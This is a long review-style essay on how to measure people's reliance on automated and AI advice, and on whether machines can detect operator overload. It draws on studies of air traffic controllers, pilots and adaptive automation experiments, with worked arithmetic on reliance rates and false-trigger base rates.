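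Questionnaires about general attitudes can be even more misleading. Lee and See mention a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. An employer who used that scale to screen out complacent supervisors might have rejected the better ones.

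Trust ratings and machine accuracy are measured in different units, so a rating alone can't show whether someone trusts a machine too much. A rating of 7 out of 10, for example, does not mean that the person thinks the machine is right 70% of the time. If researchers instead ask people how many outputs in 100 they expect to be correct, they can at least compare the answer with the machine's record, as Skitka did with the students' estimates of how much their aid reported.

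### Counting what people do with advice

Many researchers who study AI advice therefore record behaviour as well as attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that did so and found little agreement on what to measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the two simplest measures. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's decisions that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the machine's answer.

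Neither measure takes account of whether the machine was right. Someone who matches a machine's answers 90% of the time may be accepting all its correct answers and rejecting all its errors, or may be ignoring it and often reaching the same answer independently. It is better to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. But the first rate still includes cases where the person would have been right without the advice.

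Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by comparing people's answers before and after they saw the advice. They count only cases where the person and the machine disagree and one of them is right:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person accepted useful advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Person rejected useful advice |
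| Right | Wrong | Right | Person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad advice misled the person |

Relative AI reliance is the number of cases in the first row divided by the total for the first two rows. Relative self-reliance is the number in the third row divided by the total for the last two. A person who always defers scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

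The method requires people to give their own answer before they see the machine's, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure that collects this first answer. The procedure suits a doctor who can study a scan before switching on the software, but a pilot monitoring an autopilot does not routinely record independent estimates of the altitude. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder than they would at work, so their scores could overstate how well they would do there.

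Studies listed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) report the two rates separately, add them together, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions. The choice can change the conclusion. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice slightly more often whether or not it was right, which raises an overall score when most of the advice is right.

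### An aid that is right 90 times in 100

Separate rates for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones can also mislead if nobody considers how often each kind of answer occurs. Suppose an aid answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its supervisor overrides 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. The supervisor has rejected 60% of the wrong answers and accepted 90% of the right ones, but the final number of correct answers is 81 + 6 = 87, three fewer than if the supervisor had accepted everything.

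| | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct answers overridden, of 90 | Final correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Supervisor in the example | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| More selective supervisor | 3 | 1 | 92 |
| Overrides 15 answers at random (average) | 1.5 | 13.5 | 78 |

Anyone who scored these people only on the errors they caught would put the supervisor with 87 correct answers first, ahead of the one with 92. Catching errors must be scored together with leaving correct output alone. (Assessing an individual supervisor on the job brings further difficulties, because real errors may be rare.)

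The supervisor in the example has some skill, because 15 random overrides would have left only 78 correct answers on average, but overrides too readily. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an override is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and only 6 of these 15 were right. The supervisor could improve by accepting the machine's answer in the most doubtful cases, even without getting better at spotting errors.

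Calibrated trust in the aid as a whole would not be enough for a supervisor to exceed the aid's 90% accuracy. A supervisor who knows only that overall rate should accept every answer. To do better, the supervisor needs a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, either from independent information or from a display of the aid's confidence in each case.

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of the aid's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the supervisor accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the supervisor corrects. Final accuracy is

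*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is better than accepting everything only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). At the same rates, the same supervisor would raise accuracy to 84% with an aid that is right 80% of the time, but lower it to 89.7% with an aid that is right 99% of the time. A supervisor who improves accuracy with a mediocre aid can therefore reduce it after an upgrade, without doing anything differently.

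The example can also illustrate Schemmer and colleagues' rates. Suppose the supervisor first answers all 100 questions alone and gets 67 right. The aid then gives right advice in 30 cases where the first answer was wrong, and the supervisor accepts it in 21, for a relative AI reliance of 70%. It gives wrong advice in 7 cases where the first answer was right, and the supervisor resists it in 6, for a relative self-reliance of 86%. Both rates look respectable, and the aid has raised the supervisor's score from 67 to 87, but the aid alone would have scored 90.

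Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) report that experiments have shown people often fail to distinguish correct AI recommendations from wrong ones well enough to complement the AI, and that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

### Benchmarks that include the stakes

Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. If missing one of the aid's errors does *c* times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, accepting everything does 10*c* units of harm. The supervisor in the example misses 4 errors and overrides 9 correct answers, which does 4*c* + 9 units. Supervision is therefore worthwhile when *c* is greater than 1.5, ignoring the supervisor's time. In a cancer clinic, where a missed tumour may be far worse than an unnecessary second scan, the supervisor with 87 correct answers could be the right one to employ.

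Guo et al. (2024) used statistical decision theory, a way of working out the best choice from the probability and value of each outcome, to measure reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes this approach as assuming known values, rational updating of beliefs and an optimal benchmark. Such a benchmark is attractive because it can allow for errors that the supervisor has no way to detect. If 2 of an aid's 10 errors leave no trace in anything the supervisor can see, the supervisor could catch them only by luck, and it would be unfair to count them as failures of judgement.

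The weakness of this measure is that someone has to put a number on how bad a missed tumour or a needless scan is, and the ranking of supervisors may depend on those numbers. Where people disagree about them, it would be more honest to report the mistakes of each kind and the range of *c* over which supervision is worthwhile.

### The 2026 criticisms

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but argue that researchers apply it far beyond them. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but that isn't enough to determine whether following it was a good decision.

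Lee and See's account already contains part of the answer. The tool's purpose was to find the shortest route, but the hiker needed a safe one. Trust specific to that purpose would have covered only the tool's claim about distance. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the usual experiments would record only that the hiker accepted correct advice.

Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires someone to know whether the machine's output is correct, and for many important decisions nobody does. That is true when the decision is made, but the answer often becomes available later. A biopsy may settle what a scan showed, for example. An organisation can also insert test cases with known answers. Where the outcome depends partly on luck, researchers can score a decision against the information available at the time. They should not use an accuracy-based measure for questions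 that never get an answer.

They also question the assumption that the user's standard is stable. An AI may change what its user believes or wants, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording people's goals before they see any advice, much as Schemmer and colleagues record first answers. But comparing goals before and after the advice will not show whether a change was a distortion or an improvement. Someone who learns from an AI that a treatment has a serious side effect, for example, may have good reason to want something different.

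Finally, Benk and Sokol say that calibration treats the options and aims of a decision as already settled, when working them out is often the difficult part. The options and aims are fairly fixed in much of the work where research on trust in automation began. A crew that has selected an altitude of 2,000 feet knows what the autopilot is supposed to do, so it makes sense to ask whether to rely on it. The objection is stronger when a manager asks a chatbot which of two offices to close and never asks whether either should close.

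Raees and Papangelis raise more practical concerns about the 22 experiments they reviewed. Novices took part in 20 of them, about a third used simulated AI systems, and researchers mostly measured one-off interactions. These limits cast doubt on the size of the effects more than on the measures, since researchers could make the same counts with professionals over months of work. They also mean that a rate from an online experiment poorly predicts how a trained operator will behave after a year with the same machine.

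They also point out that most of the measures assume an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Text from a generative AI may be partly right, and a user can edit it. Researchers could split the text into claims and score what the user does with each. They would still need to weight the claims by importance and check for omissions, since a summary of a patient's notes can be accurate in every sentence but leave out an allergy.

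Researchers do not agree on which measures to use, but they could largely avoid this problem by publishing the number of cases for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and stating whether each was correct. Readers could then calculate whichever rates they preferred. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no single correct answer when the advice is personal or moral. In those cases, the counts would show how often people changed their minds but not whether they should have.

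## Can a machine tell when its operator has too much to do?

An operator who knows exactly how far to trust a machine may still miss a fault because they have no time to check for it. A machine that could detect overload could step in to help, but Wiener and Curry doubted in 1980 that this was practical. They wrote that sensing overload is "very difficult" for a computer in "most complex systems", which leaves open that it might be easy in simple systems and possible, with enough effort, in complex ones.

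Researchers have been working for decades on adaptive automation, in which the machine decides when to take over a task and when to hand it back. It can base that decision on events in the task, the operator's performance or signals from the operator's body. All three methods have had some success in simulators, but it is much less clear that they detect overload.

### Why workload is hard to observe

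Bainbridge (1974), in *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load*, gave reasons to expect that detecting overload would be difficult, several years before Wiener and Curry did. People doing physical work usually get more done by working harder, but in mental work there are often several ways to reach an acceptable result, and some take much less thought than others. People switch between these methods as demand changes.

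Bainbridge's clearest example comes from Sperandio's 1971 study of controllers who guide aircraft in to land. When they had four aircraft, the controllers worked out the shortest route to the runway for each one. When they had eight, they sent the aircraft to a holding point with a standard approach to the runway. Both methods were equally safe. The standard method involved more talking, but it was routine, and the controllers needed to know less about each aircraft. Traffic had doubled, but the mental work may have grown very little. A computer that counted aircraft or radio calls would have recorded a sharp rise in workload, even though the controllers had found a way to limit it.

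Operators can also put in different amounts of thought and get the same results. Those who controlled the power supply to steel furnaces had three main ways of working out how far they were from their target, some much more complicated than others. Bainbridge found no observable difference in how well the operators met the main target, so their results would not have shown who was thinking hardest.

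How much mental work a person can do depends on experience, motivation and fatigue. When traffic builds up, experienced controllers switch to a simpler method earlier than inexperienced ones. People can also work harder for a while, so their results may hold steady until neither extra effort nor a simpler method is enough.

Even when an operator's performance breaks down, a machine may not detect it. In a 1943 study of fatigue that Bainbridge cites, Bartlett found that tired people carried out each action adequately, but in the wrong order or at the wrong time. A computer that checked each action separately would have missed these errors. The operators did not notice that their methods had changed, so asking people how they are coping is not dependable either.

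Performance can be a misleading sign of how much an operator has to do. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) gave 72 people four tasks at once: tracking a target with a joystick, monitoring a system, managing resources and answering communications. As the load rose from low to high, people got worse at tracking and at managing resources. But their accuracy on communications rose at every step, and they monitored the system slightly better at moderate load than at low load, although their responses on both tasks became slower. A computer that judged them by their accuracy on communications would have rated them as coping best under the highest load.

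### Counting events in the task

The simplest trigger for extra help is based on the task rather than the operator. Air traffic control computers already count the aircraft in each sector and record when others are due, so they could switch on extra help whenever the number passes a limit. Operators don't have to wear sensors, and the help can start before traffic gets heavy.

In an early trial in the 1990s, air traffic controllers handled simulated traffic with an automated aid that was always off, always on, or on only when traffic was heavy. Physiological measurements suggested that shifting work between controller and computer as traffic changed could keep workload under control. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but in heavy traffic the controllers' pupils were about as wide with the aid always on as with it always off. The researchers thought the pupils might already have been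 at their widest. If so, pupil size could not show whether the aid was helping in heavy traffic, when controllers most needed help.

The number of aircraft is a reasonable guide to controllers' average workload. In another simulation from that period, ten experienced American controllers rated their workload at 49 out of 100 with 11 aircraft and 71 with 17. The count is less useful for deciding when a particular controller needs help, because a limit of 14 aircraft might be too high for a trainee and needlessly low for a veteran. It also ignores how the aircraft are arranged, and a few on crossing paths may need more thought than many flying well apart.

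Counting events fails completely when the work comes from something the computer does not count. The crew of Flight 401 had little to do by any count of flying tasks, but the count would have left out the jammed light fitting that kept them busy.

### Measuring performance on a side task

A computer can estimate how much capacity the operator has left instead of how much work there is. If the main job takes up nearly all of that capacity, performance on a less important task will usually suffer first, so the computer can use that performance to estimate what is left.

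The ten American controllers had to click a button each time an aircraft passed a point on its route. They missed 5% of the clicks with 11 aircraft and 32% with 17. They accepted new aircraft into the sector about as quickly in heavy traffic as in moderate traffic, so a computer that timed only acceptances would not have detected the change.

The clicks were also more sensitive than the controllers' own ratings. In a version with 11 aircraft, some came too close to each other or manoeuvred to avoid it. The controllers who worked this version missed 18% of the clicks but gave almost the same average workload rating as before. They may not have noticed the extra work, or they may have kept their workload steady by clicking less.

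In a simulation of military robots, people supervised several unmanned vehicles and had a side task of detecting changes on a display. Automation took over part of the work when their accuracy at detecting changes fell below a threshold. This improved their accuracy and reduced their workload more than automation that did not depend on their performance. The lower workload is the more convincing result, because accuracy was also the trigger, and a score that has just dipped often recovers without help.

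A side task added only to measure workload gives more work to someone who may already have too much. If the side task matters in its own right, the operator has already begun to neglect something important by the time help arrives. A computer also cannot easily tell a struggling operator from one who has sensibly put the side task off.

The side task must also draw on the same abilities as the main job. Bainbridge cites a 1972 experiment in which people could sight-read piano music while repeating speech that they heard. An operator who is struggling to follow several voices on the radio might therefore still do well at a side task that involves clicking on a screen, so that task could reveal little about their workload.

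A computer can estimate operators' workload without giving them an extra task by judging the work they already do. Wiener and Curry observed that pilots concentrating on a difficult turn often neglect their airspeed, so a drifting airspeed might be a useful sign of overload. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), IJtsma, Borst and colleagues tried something similar with air traffic control, using the quality of people's decisions to determine how much support they received. More support made them more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and did not improve their workload ratings. This is possibly because a controller may have good reasons for a decision that the computer scores as poor, and then receives unneeded help.

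### Signals from the body

Physiological sensors might detect effort while an operator's results still look fine. Under mental strain the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, and the pupils tend to widen. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record changes in the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. But all these signals change for other reasons too. Pupils respond to light, for example, and the heart speeds up when someone is alarmed or stands up.

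Physiological signals do not always follow workload as expected. Beat-to-beat variation in heart rate usually shrinks under strain, but in one test with pilots it was smallest while they worked through a decision procedure rather than during the emergency itself. In *Pupil Dilation Variability as an Indicator of Arousal Regulation*, Neilson, Devlin and colleagues recorded the pupils of 15 air traffic control students during 32 trials of a memory task. The variability of pupil size differed between students in both magnitude and direction, so a rule that treats more variation as more strain could work for some students but not others.

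Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center developed a well-known measure from brain recordings in the 1990s, the engagement index. Brain activity contains rhythms of different speeds. Theta waves repeat roughly 4 to 8 times a second, alpha waves 8 to 13 times, and beta waves faster than that. Beta tends to be stronger when people concentrate, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. The index is

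engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

If beta power is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 0.5. If alpha then falls to 4 as the person concentrates, the index rises to 0.75. People's normal levels differ, so a computer has to measure changes from each person's own baseline. The Langley system automated a task when the index rose and handed it back to the person when the index fell.

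Any benefit from such a system could come simply from the variety of switching between manual and automatic work. One experiment tested this by using some participants' brain signals to control when a tracking task switched between the two. Each of these participants had a partner who received the same sequence of switches, regardless of the partner's own brain signals. Switching based on a person's own signals improved performance and lowered rated workload, so the timing evidently mattered.

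The engagement index is a poor measure of overload. Someone who is absorbed in the task and coping easily could have a high value. Theta waves at the front of the head also tend to strengthen as a task gets harder, which lowers the index. An overloaded person could therefore have a lower index than someone with a comfortable amount to do.

In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell more directly tested giving operators help when their workload was high, using a simulation of controlling unmanned aircraft. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to tell high workload from low using each operator's physiological signals. Operators performed better when help came at moments of high workload than when it came at random times or not at all. The comparison with random help matters because almost any aid might improve performance if it came on often enough.

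Help improved performance more when Wilson and Russell set the difficult version of the task separately for each operator than when they set it at the same level for everyone, based on the group's average. A working system of this kind would need to establish how much each operator can handle and then record that person's signals under light and heavy load.

### New people and new sessions

A detector that worked on anyone at the controls would be much more convenient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, designed a method for this and tested it on eight air traffic controllers. They recorded the controllers' brain activity through 59 electrodes in five simulated scenarios, ranging from rest to handling an emergency. The program had to identify the scenario from one second of recording.

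The program was right 82% of the time when it had trained on earlier recordings of the same controller, but 29% of the time when it had trained only on the other seven controllers. Guessing would give about 20%, and the twelve rival methods the researchers tried scored between 20% and 26% on new controllers.

One reason is that patterns of connection in the brain vary greatly from person to person. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which brain recordings of one person doing different tasks were often more alike than recordings of different people doing the same task. A program may therefore learn features specific to the people it was trained on, which don't help it assess anyone else. Filtering out these features helped, but the researchers had only eight controllers to train the program on.

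Sale and colleagues also found a large drop when they recorded 72 people with an ordinary webcam. Their program used movements of the head, eyes and mouth to classify workload as low, moderate or high. The table compares its accuracy with that of the brain recordings, including those in two larger public datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

| What the program had to distinguish | Familiar people | New people | Guessing, if all levels are equally common |
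|---|---|---|---|
| Five air traffic scenarios, from brain recordings | 82% | 29% | 20% |
| Three levels of multitasking, from a webcam | 85% | 43% | 33% |
| Rest and multitasking, from brain recordings | 96% | 81% | 50% |
| Rest and mental arithmetic, from brain recordings | 88% | 75% | 50% |

With new people, the programs did best when they only had to tell work from rest, which is much easier than telling a busy supervisor from an overloaded one. The webcam was less accurate for new people than simple scores of task speed and accuracy, which gave the right level 51% of the time. For familiar people, the webcam was far more accurate than the scores, at 85% against 55%.

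Sale and colleagues' accuracy figure of 85% is probably too high. They cut the recordings into one-minute pieces, each overlapping the next by 30 seconds, and drew pieces for training and testing at random. The program could have trained on part of a minute it later had to classify. When the researchers trained it on a short earlier session by the same person, its accuracy in the main session was only 37%, close to guessing. A real system would face a similar problem if operators calibrated it before a shift and used it during the shift.

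Calibrating within the main session worked better. Programs trained for individual participants averaged 50% accuracy with two minutes of data at each level of load. With 11 minutes at each level, the average was 73% and still rising. Accuracy then ranged from 23% to 98% across participants, so an employer could not assume that the same calibration would be enough for everybody.

A camera can also detect movements that come from the task rather than from strain. In this experiment, people's mouths moved more as the load increased, probably because they had more communications to answer. They also looked down more, probably towards the keyboard. These movements help a program recognise a heavy load in this task, but someone could be just as busy in a job that involves no talking or typing.

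Wearable sensors have done fairly well at classifying stress and effort in new people. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports an average score of 0.71 for 21 participants when the model had not trained on the person it was classifying. But stress and effort are different from overload, since people can feel stressed when they have little to do, and they can work hard and still cope.

The other experiments have a similar weakness, because they label workload by how demanding the researchers made the task. A controller who handles the emergency scenario comfortably still counts as being under the highest load. A program could therefore classify every scenario correctly without detecting that someone was about to fail. Wilson and Russell came closer to measuring overload by setting the difficult level separately for each operator.

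### Cameras that monitor drivers

Some cars already have cameras that monitor the driver. They typically track where the driver is looking and how far the eyelids are closed, so that the car can warn someone who has looked away from the road for too long or seems to be falling asleep. But distraction and sleepiness are different from high workload. A driver joining a busy motorway in heavy rain may be close to the limit of what they can handle while alert and watching the road.

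A camera might mistake overload for sleepiness. Sale and colleagues found that people's eyes were slightly narrower under high load. This suggests that eyelid position alone could be ambiguous, although they were not testing a car's system. A mistake could lead to the wrong response, since a sleepy driver needs rousing and an overloaded one needs fewer interruptions.

Gaze may be more useful for detecting a missed check than for estimating workload. An eye tracker on Flight 401 might have shown that nobody was looking at the altimeters, and a computer could then have alerted the crew without estimating their workload. This would not have been a complete safeguard, because people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

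### Why most triggers could be false

Overload is rare in many jobs, so most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with an alarm for any rare danger. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5% of the time and a detector takes a reading every minute. It detects 85% of the overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alarm in 85% of the others (its specificity). Most detectors do worse than this on people they were not trained on.

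In 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, the operator is overloaded for 100 minutes. The detector triggers help in 85 of them and misses 15. It also triggers help in 285 of the 1,900 minutes when the operator is coping. Only 85 of its 370 triggers, or 23%, are correct. The operator would get help about 11 times an hour and need it fewer than three of those times.

The share of correct triggers depends heavily on how common overload is and on how often the detector gives a false trigger:

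| Share of time overloaded | Correct triggers with 85% specificity | Correct triggers with 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 82% |
| 20% | 59% | 96% |
| 50% | 85% | 99% |

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because researchers usually make high workload common. If people spend half of an experiment under high load, a detector with 85% sensitivity and specificity will be right 85% of the times it triggers. In an ordinary control room, where high load is rarer, the same detector could be wrong most of the times it triggers.

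A designer could require two positive readings in a row. If the errors in successive readings were independent, and each overload lasted long enough, this would raise the share of correct triggers from 23% to 63%. It would also delay help and reduce sensitivity to 72%. The improvement would probably be smaller, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, someone who naturally moves quickly may falsely trigger a camera-based detector minute after minute.

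Whether 23% is acceptable depends on what each trigger does. With 285 false triggers for every 85 correct ones, help is worthwhile only if a correct trigger does at least 3.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. Hiding unimportant details on a screen could meet that threshold. Taking over the controls probably would not, because a false trigger interrupts someone who was coping and gives them another machine to watch. Missed cases matter too, because an operator who has come to expect help may stop managing their own workload and then get no help when they need it.

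### Where a detector could be useful

Some designers have limited the consequences of a false trigger. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant called CODA that may take on only non-critical tasks, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The assistant combines information about traffic, the demands of current tasks and the controller's state, and uses short-term predictions to offer help before a peak. Depending on which of its three modes it is in, it provides information, recommends an action and waits for approval, or starts an action that the controller can veto.

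Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in workshops with experienced controllers, and their paper does not measure whether it improves performance. Combining sources could correct some mistakes, such as inferring overload from heavy traffic when the controller is coping well, but not a mistake that all the sources share. Even a veto takes attention, which an overloaded controller has little of.

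Wiener and Curry's claim is now too pessimistic for systems in which most of the work comes from events that a computer can count. An air traffic control system can predict a busy period well enough to offer minor help. It may also be possible to detect strain in a particular controller, since the same people do similar work every day and could provide recordings for calibration. Collecting those recordings would be awkward because it means overloading the controllers, which is safe only in a simulator. Sale and colleagues' results also suggest that a detector calibrated in one session may fail in the next.

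The claim still largely holds for systems in which overload comes from unexpected trouble, such as a cockpit or a process plant in an emergency. The computer may have no count of the extra work and no recordings of how the operator behaves under such pressure. Operators still have to judge for themselves when to hand work to the automation, although Bartlett's study suggests that tired people may not notice when they need to.

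## Should the operator or the machine decide when automation takes over?

Wiener and Curry reasoned that operators must notice overload themselves and call for help, because a computer can hardly detect it. This assumes that operators notice overload better than the computer does and still have time to ask for help. Both assumptions are doubtful, because tired people may not realise that their work has slipped, as in Bartlett's study, and asking for help usually means pressing keys or entering settings when they have the least time.

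Adaptable automation, the alternative to adaptive automation, lets the operator decide when the machine takes over or returns a task, as with an ordinary autopilot. Operators of adaptable systems should find it easier to remember which tasks are theirs because they made every change, but each change is one more decision for them. An adaptive system makes that decision for them, but it can act on a false reading and leave them unsure which tasks are theirs.

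### Students who could call for help

Montgomery (2001) compared the two approaches in a study for NASA, *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*. Seventeen students had to keep two water reservoirs between set levels as their main task. They also had to click on bars when they turned red, and to reset any of four gauges that rose too high. A computer could take over the gauges. In one version, the students switched this help on and off with a key. In the others, the computer switched it on when their performance fell below a threshold, and either the student or the computer switched it off.

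Students who decided for themselves when to use the help had it on for about 19 display updates per session, compared with an average of 53 when the computer switched it on and the student switched it off. They did not use it more when the reservoirs became harder to control, which is when Wiener and Curry would want an operator to call for help. They missed 14% of the gauge events, compared with 5% when the computer switched the help on after a decline in any of the three tasks and the student switched it off.

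But the students had a good reason to hold back, because they earned 20 points for each gauge event they caught and nothing for those the computer caught. On average they scored 1,714 points when they made the decisions and 1,367 in the version with 5% of events missed. When Montgomery added points for the computer's estimated catches, the scores were almost equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. None of the versions improved control of the reservoirs, so the attention freed by the computer's help did not benefit the main job.

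Students also lost track of who was handling the gauges when the computer did the switching. While help was on, they pressed gauge keys by mistake in 1.4% of updates if they had switched it on themselves, 6.1% if only the computer could switch it on, and 9.4% if the computer switched it both on and off.

### Help that came too late

Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, tested whether an aid should stay on or switch on and off during a task. Sixty students drove a simulated unmanned ground vehicle along a route, looked for armed enemies in its video feed and reported changes to the symbols on a map. Half of them had an aid that beeped whenever the map changed, and the other half had an aid that drove the vehicle. Each student worked with the aid always on and with an adaptive version that switched on when the map task became harder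 and off when it became easier.

Taylor concluded that adaptive driving help was clearly detrimental because it increased workload and reduced performance. The scores are more mixed than that suggests.

| | Aid always on | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified, with the beep | 60% | 50% |
| Map changes identified, with the driving aid | 43% | 41% |
| Threats spotted, both groups together | 71% | 75% |

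Heart recordings suggested that workload was lower with the adaptive beep than with the constant beep, but higher with the adaptive driving aid than with the constant one. This is plausible because the beep helped with the task whose difficulty changed, while the driving aid took over a task that stayed easy.

The adaptive aids turned on or off three minutes after each change in demand, to imitate the time a detector might need to notice the change. They were therefore on for only half of the busy minutes, and half of the time they were on fell in quiet minutes. A faster system might have done better. The students could not switch the aids themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would have timed the help better.

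### The cost of engaging an aid

An operator who needs help and knows it is available may still be right not to use it. Suppose watching some gauges takes 20 seconds of an operator's attention every minute. An aid can do the watching, but it takes 8 seconds to set up and 5 seconds a minute to check. Taking the job back takes another 7 seconds, because the operator has to read all the gauges again.

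| Time the aid is on | Seconds of watching saved | Seconds spent checking | Seconds spent on set-up and taking back | Net saving in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 2.5 | 15 | −7.5 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The aid saves attention only if it runs for more than (*s* + *r*) / (*h* − *w*) minutes, where *h* is the attention the job takes per minute by hand, *w* is the attention checking takes per minute, *s* is the set-up time and *r* is the time to take the job back. If checking takes as much attention as doing the job, the aid never saves any.

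The operator has to set up an aid before it saves any time, and may be busiest at that point. An aid that saves 30 seconds over three minutes doesn't help someone who must answer a warning within five seconds. Operators can also skip checking the aid, which makes it look better by raising the saving over three minutes from 30 seconds to 45. The busier they are, the more tempted they are to do this.

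Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, studied a case where the drawbacks seem to have outweighed the benefits. Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four other helicopters. The designers expected them to engage the autopilot before typing and fly by hand afterwards, but none of the five did. Two used the autopilot nearly all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth regardless of whether they were typing.

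The autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds to engage, and most typing sessions lasted 5 to 15 seconds. Some happened during emergencies, when a delay could mean losing a helicopter. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. If the pilot let go of the controls to type without engaging the autopilot, the scout coasted safely to a stop.

Kirlik worked out the best strategy with a Markov decision process, a model in which the best action depends only on the present state. The state was whether the pilot was flying by hand or on autopilot, and whether there was anything to type. The model assigned a value to each second of flying and a penalty to each second of delay in typing. Typing took 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between sessions.

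Suppose that manual flying is worth 1.4 times as much per second as autopilot flying, and that delays carry no penalty. If the autopilot takes one second to engage, the strategy the designers expected is best, earning about 1.3 units a second. If it takes more than seven seconds, the pilot does best by never using it, earning 1.1 units a second. When each second of delay carries a penalty five times the value of a second of autopilot flying, switching for each typing session is best only if the autopilot engages within about a second.

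Kirlik concluded that many of the pilots may have been acting appropriately. The model cannot show that they reasoned this way, and Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely. The model also leaves out the time needed to check the autopilot, which would make switching even less attractive. *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, the 1993 article that came out of this work, notes more generally that an aid removes some demands but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it. Managers who see an unused aid should therefore measure how long it takes to engage before sending anyone for training.

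### What people base the choice on

People also compare the machine with themselves. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) cites Lee and Moray (1994) for the finding that people often forgo automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly predict that use depends on the difference in reliability between the aid and manual operation. Neither comparison includes set-up time, so someone may think the autopilot flies better than they do and still sensibly leave it off for a ten-second job.

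Experience also affects when people choose automation. In the 1990s Victor Riley compared airline pilots with students on a computer task that they could do by hand or leave to automation. The pilots relied on the automation more than the students did, even when it was failing. Years of work with dependable autopilots could explain this, although the groups also differed in other ways. The result suggests that professionals may need more practice at turning automation off than at turning it on. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences on the choice, but conclude that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation and when.

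People sometimes hand over work without really choosing to. In an experiment at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Bindewald found that when a software agent did tasks faster than its human partner, the person tended to come to rely on it and slip into the role of supervisor.

The quiz matches in *AI, Take the Wheel* show how well people time the decision when they have something to win. In one part of each match, an AI teammate could answer a question without anyone on the team seeing its answer first. A wrong answer shut the team out of that question and could lose it five points. Teams could mute an AI between questions, but it then stayed muted for the rest of the game. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

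The researchers compared the time of each muting with the best time for someone who knew in advance how the AI would perform. Only 9% of mutings came at the best time. Teams muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, so they had delegated to an AI that was costing them points. In the other 18%, they muted it too early and lost its later correct answers. These early mutings missed the best time by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20, more than the late ones did.

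Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and they gained 79% of what perfect timing would have earned them. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. These figures are estimates, since nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly in the AI's place. Perfect timing is also a harsh standard, because a team that waits to see an AI fail will usually mute it late.

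### Letting the machine propose

A computer can suggest a change and leave the operator to make it. In a second experiment with 18 students, Montgomery had the computer sound a tone when it was time to hand over the gauges or take them back. If the student ignored the tone, the display changed colour step by step from white to red. Prompted students caught 90% of gauge events, compared with 95% when the computer turned the automation on by itself and 86% when students had no prompting. Prompted students used the automation about twice as much as unprompted students.

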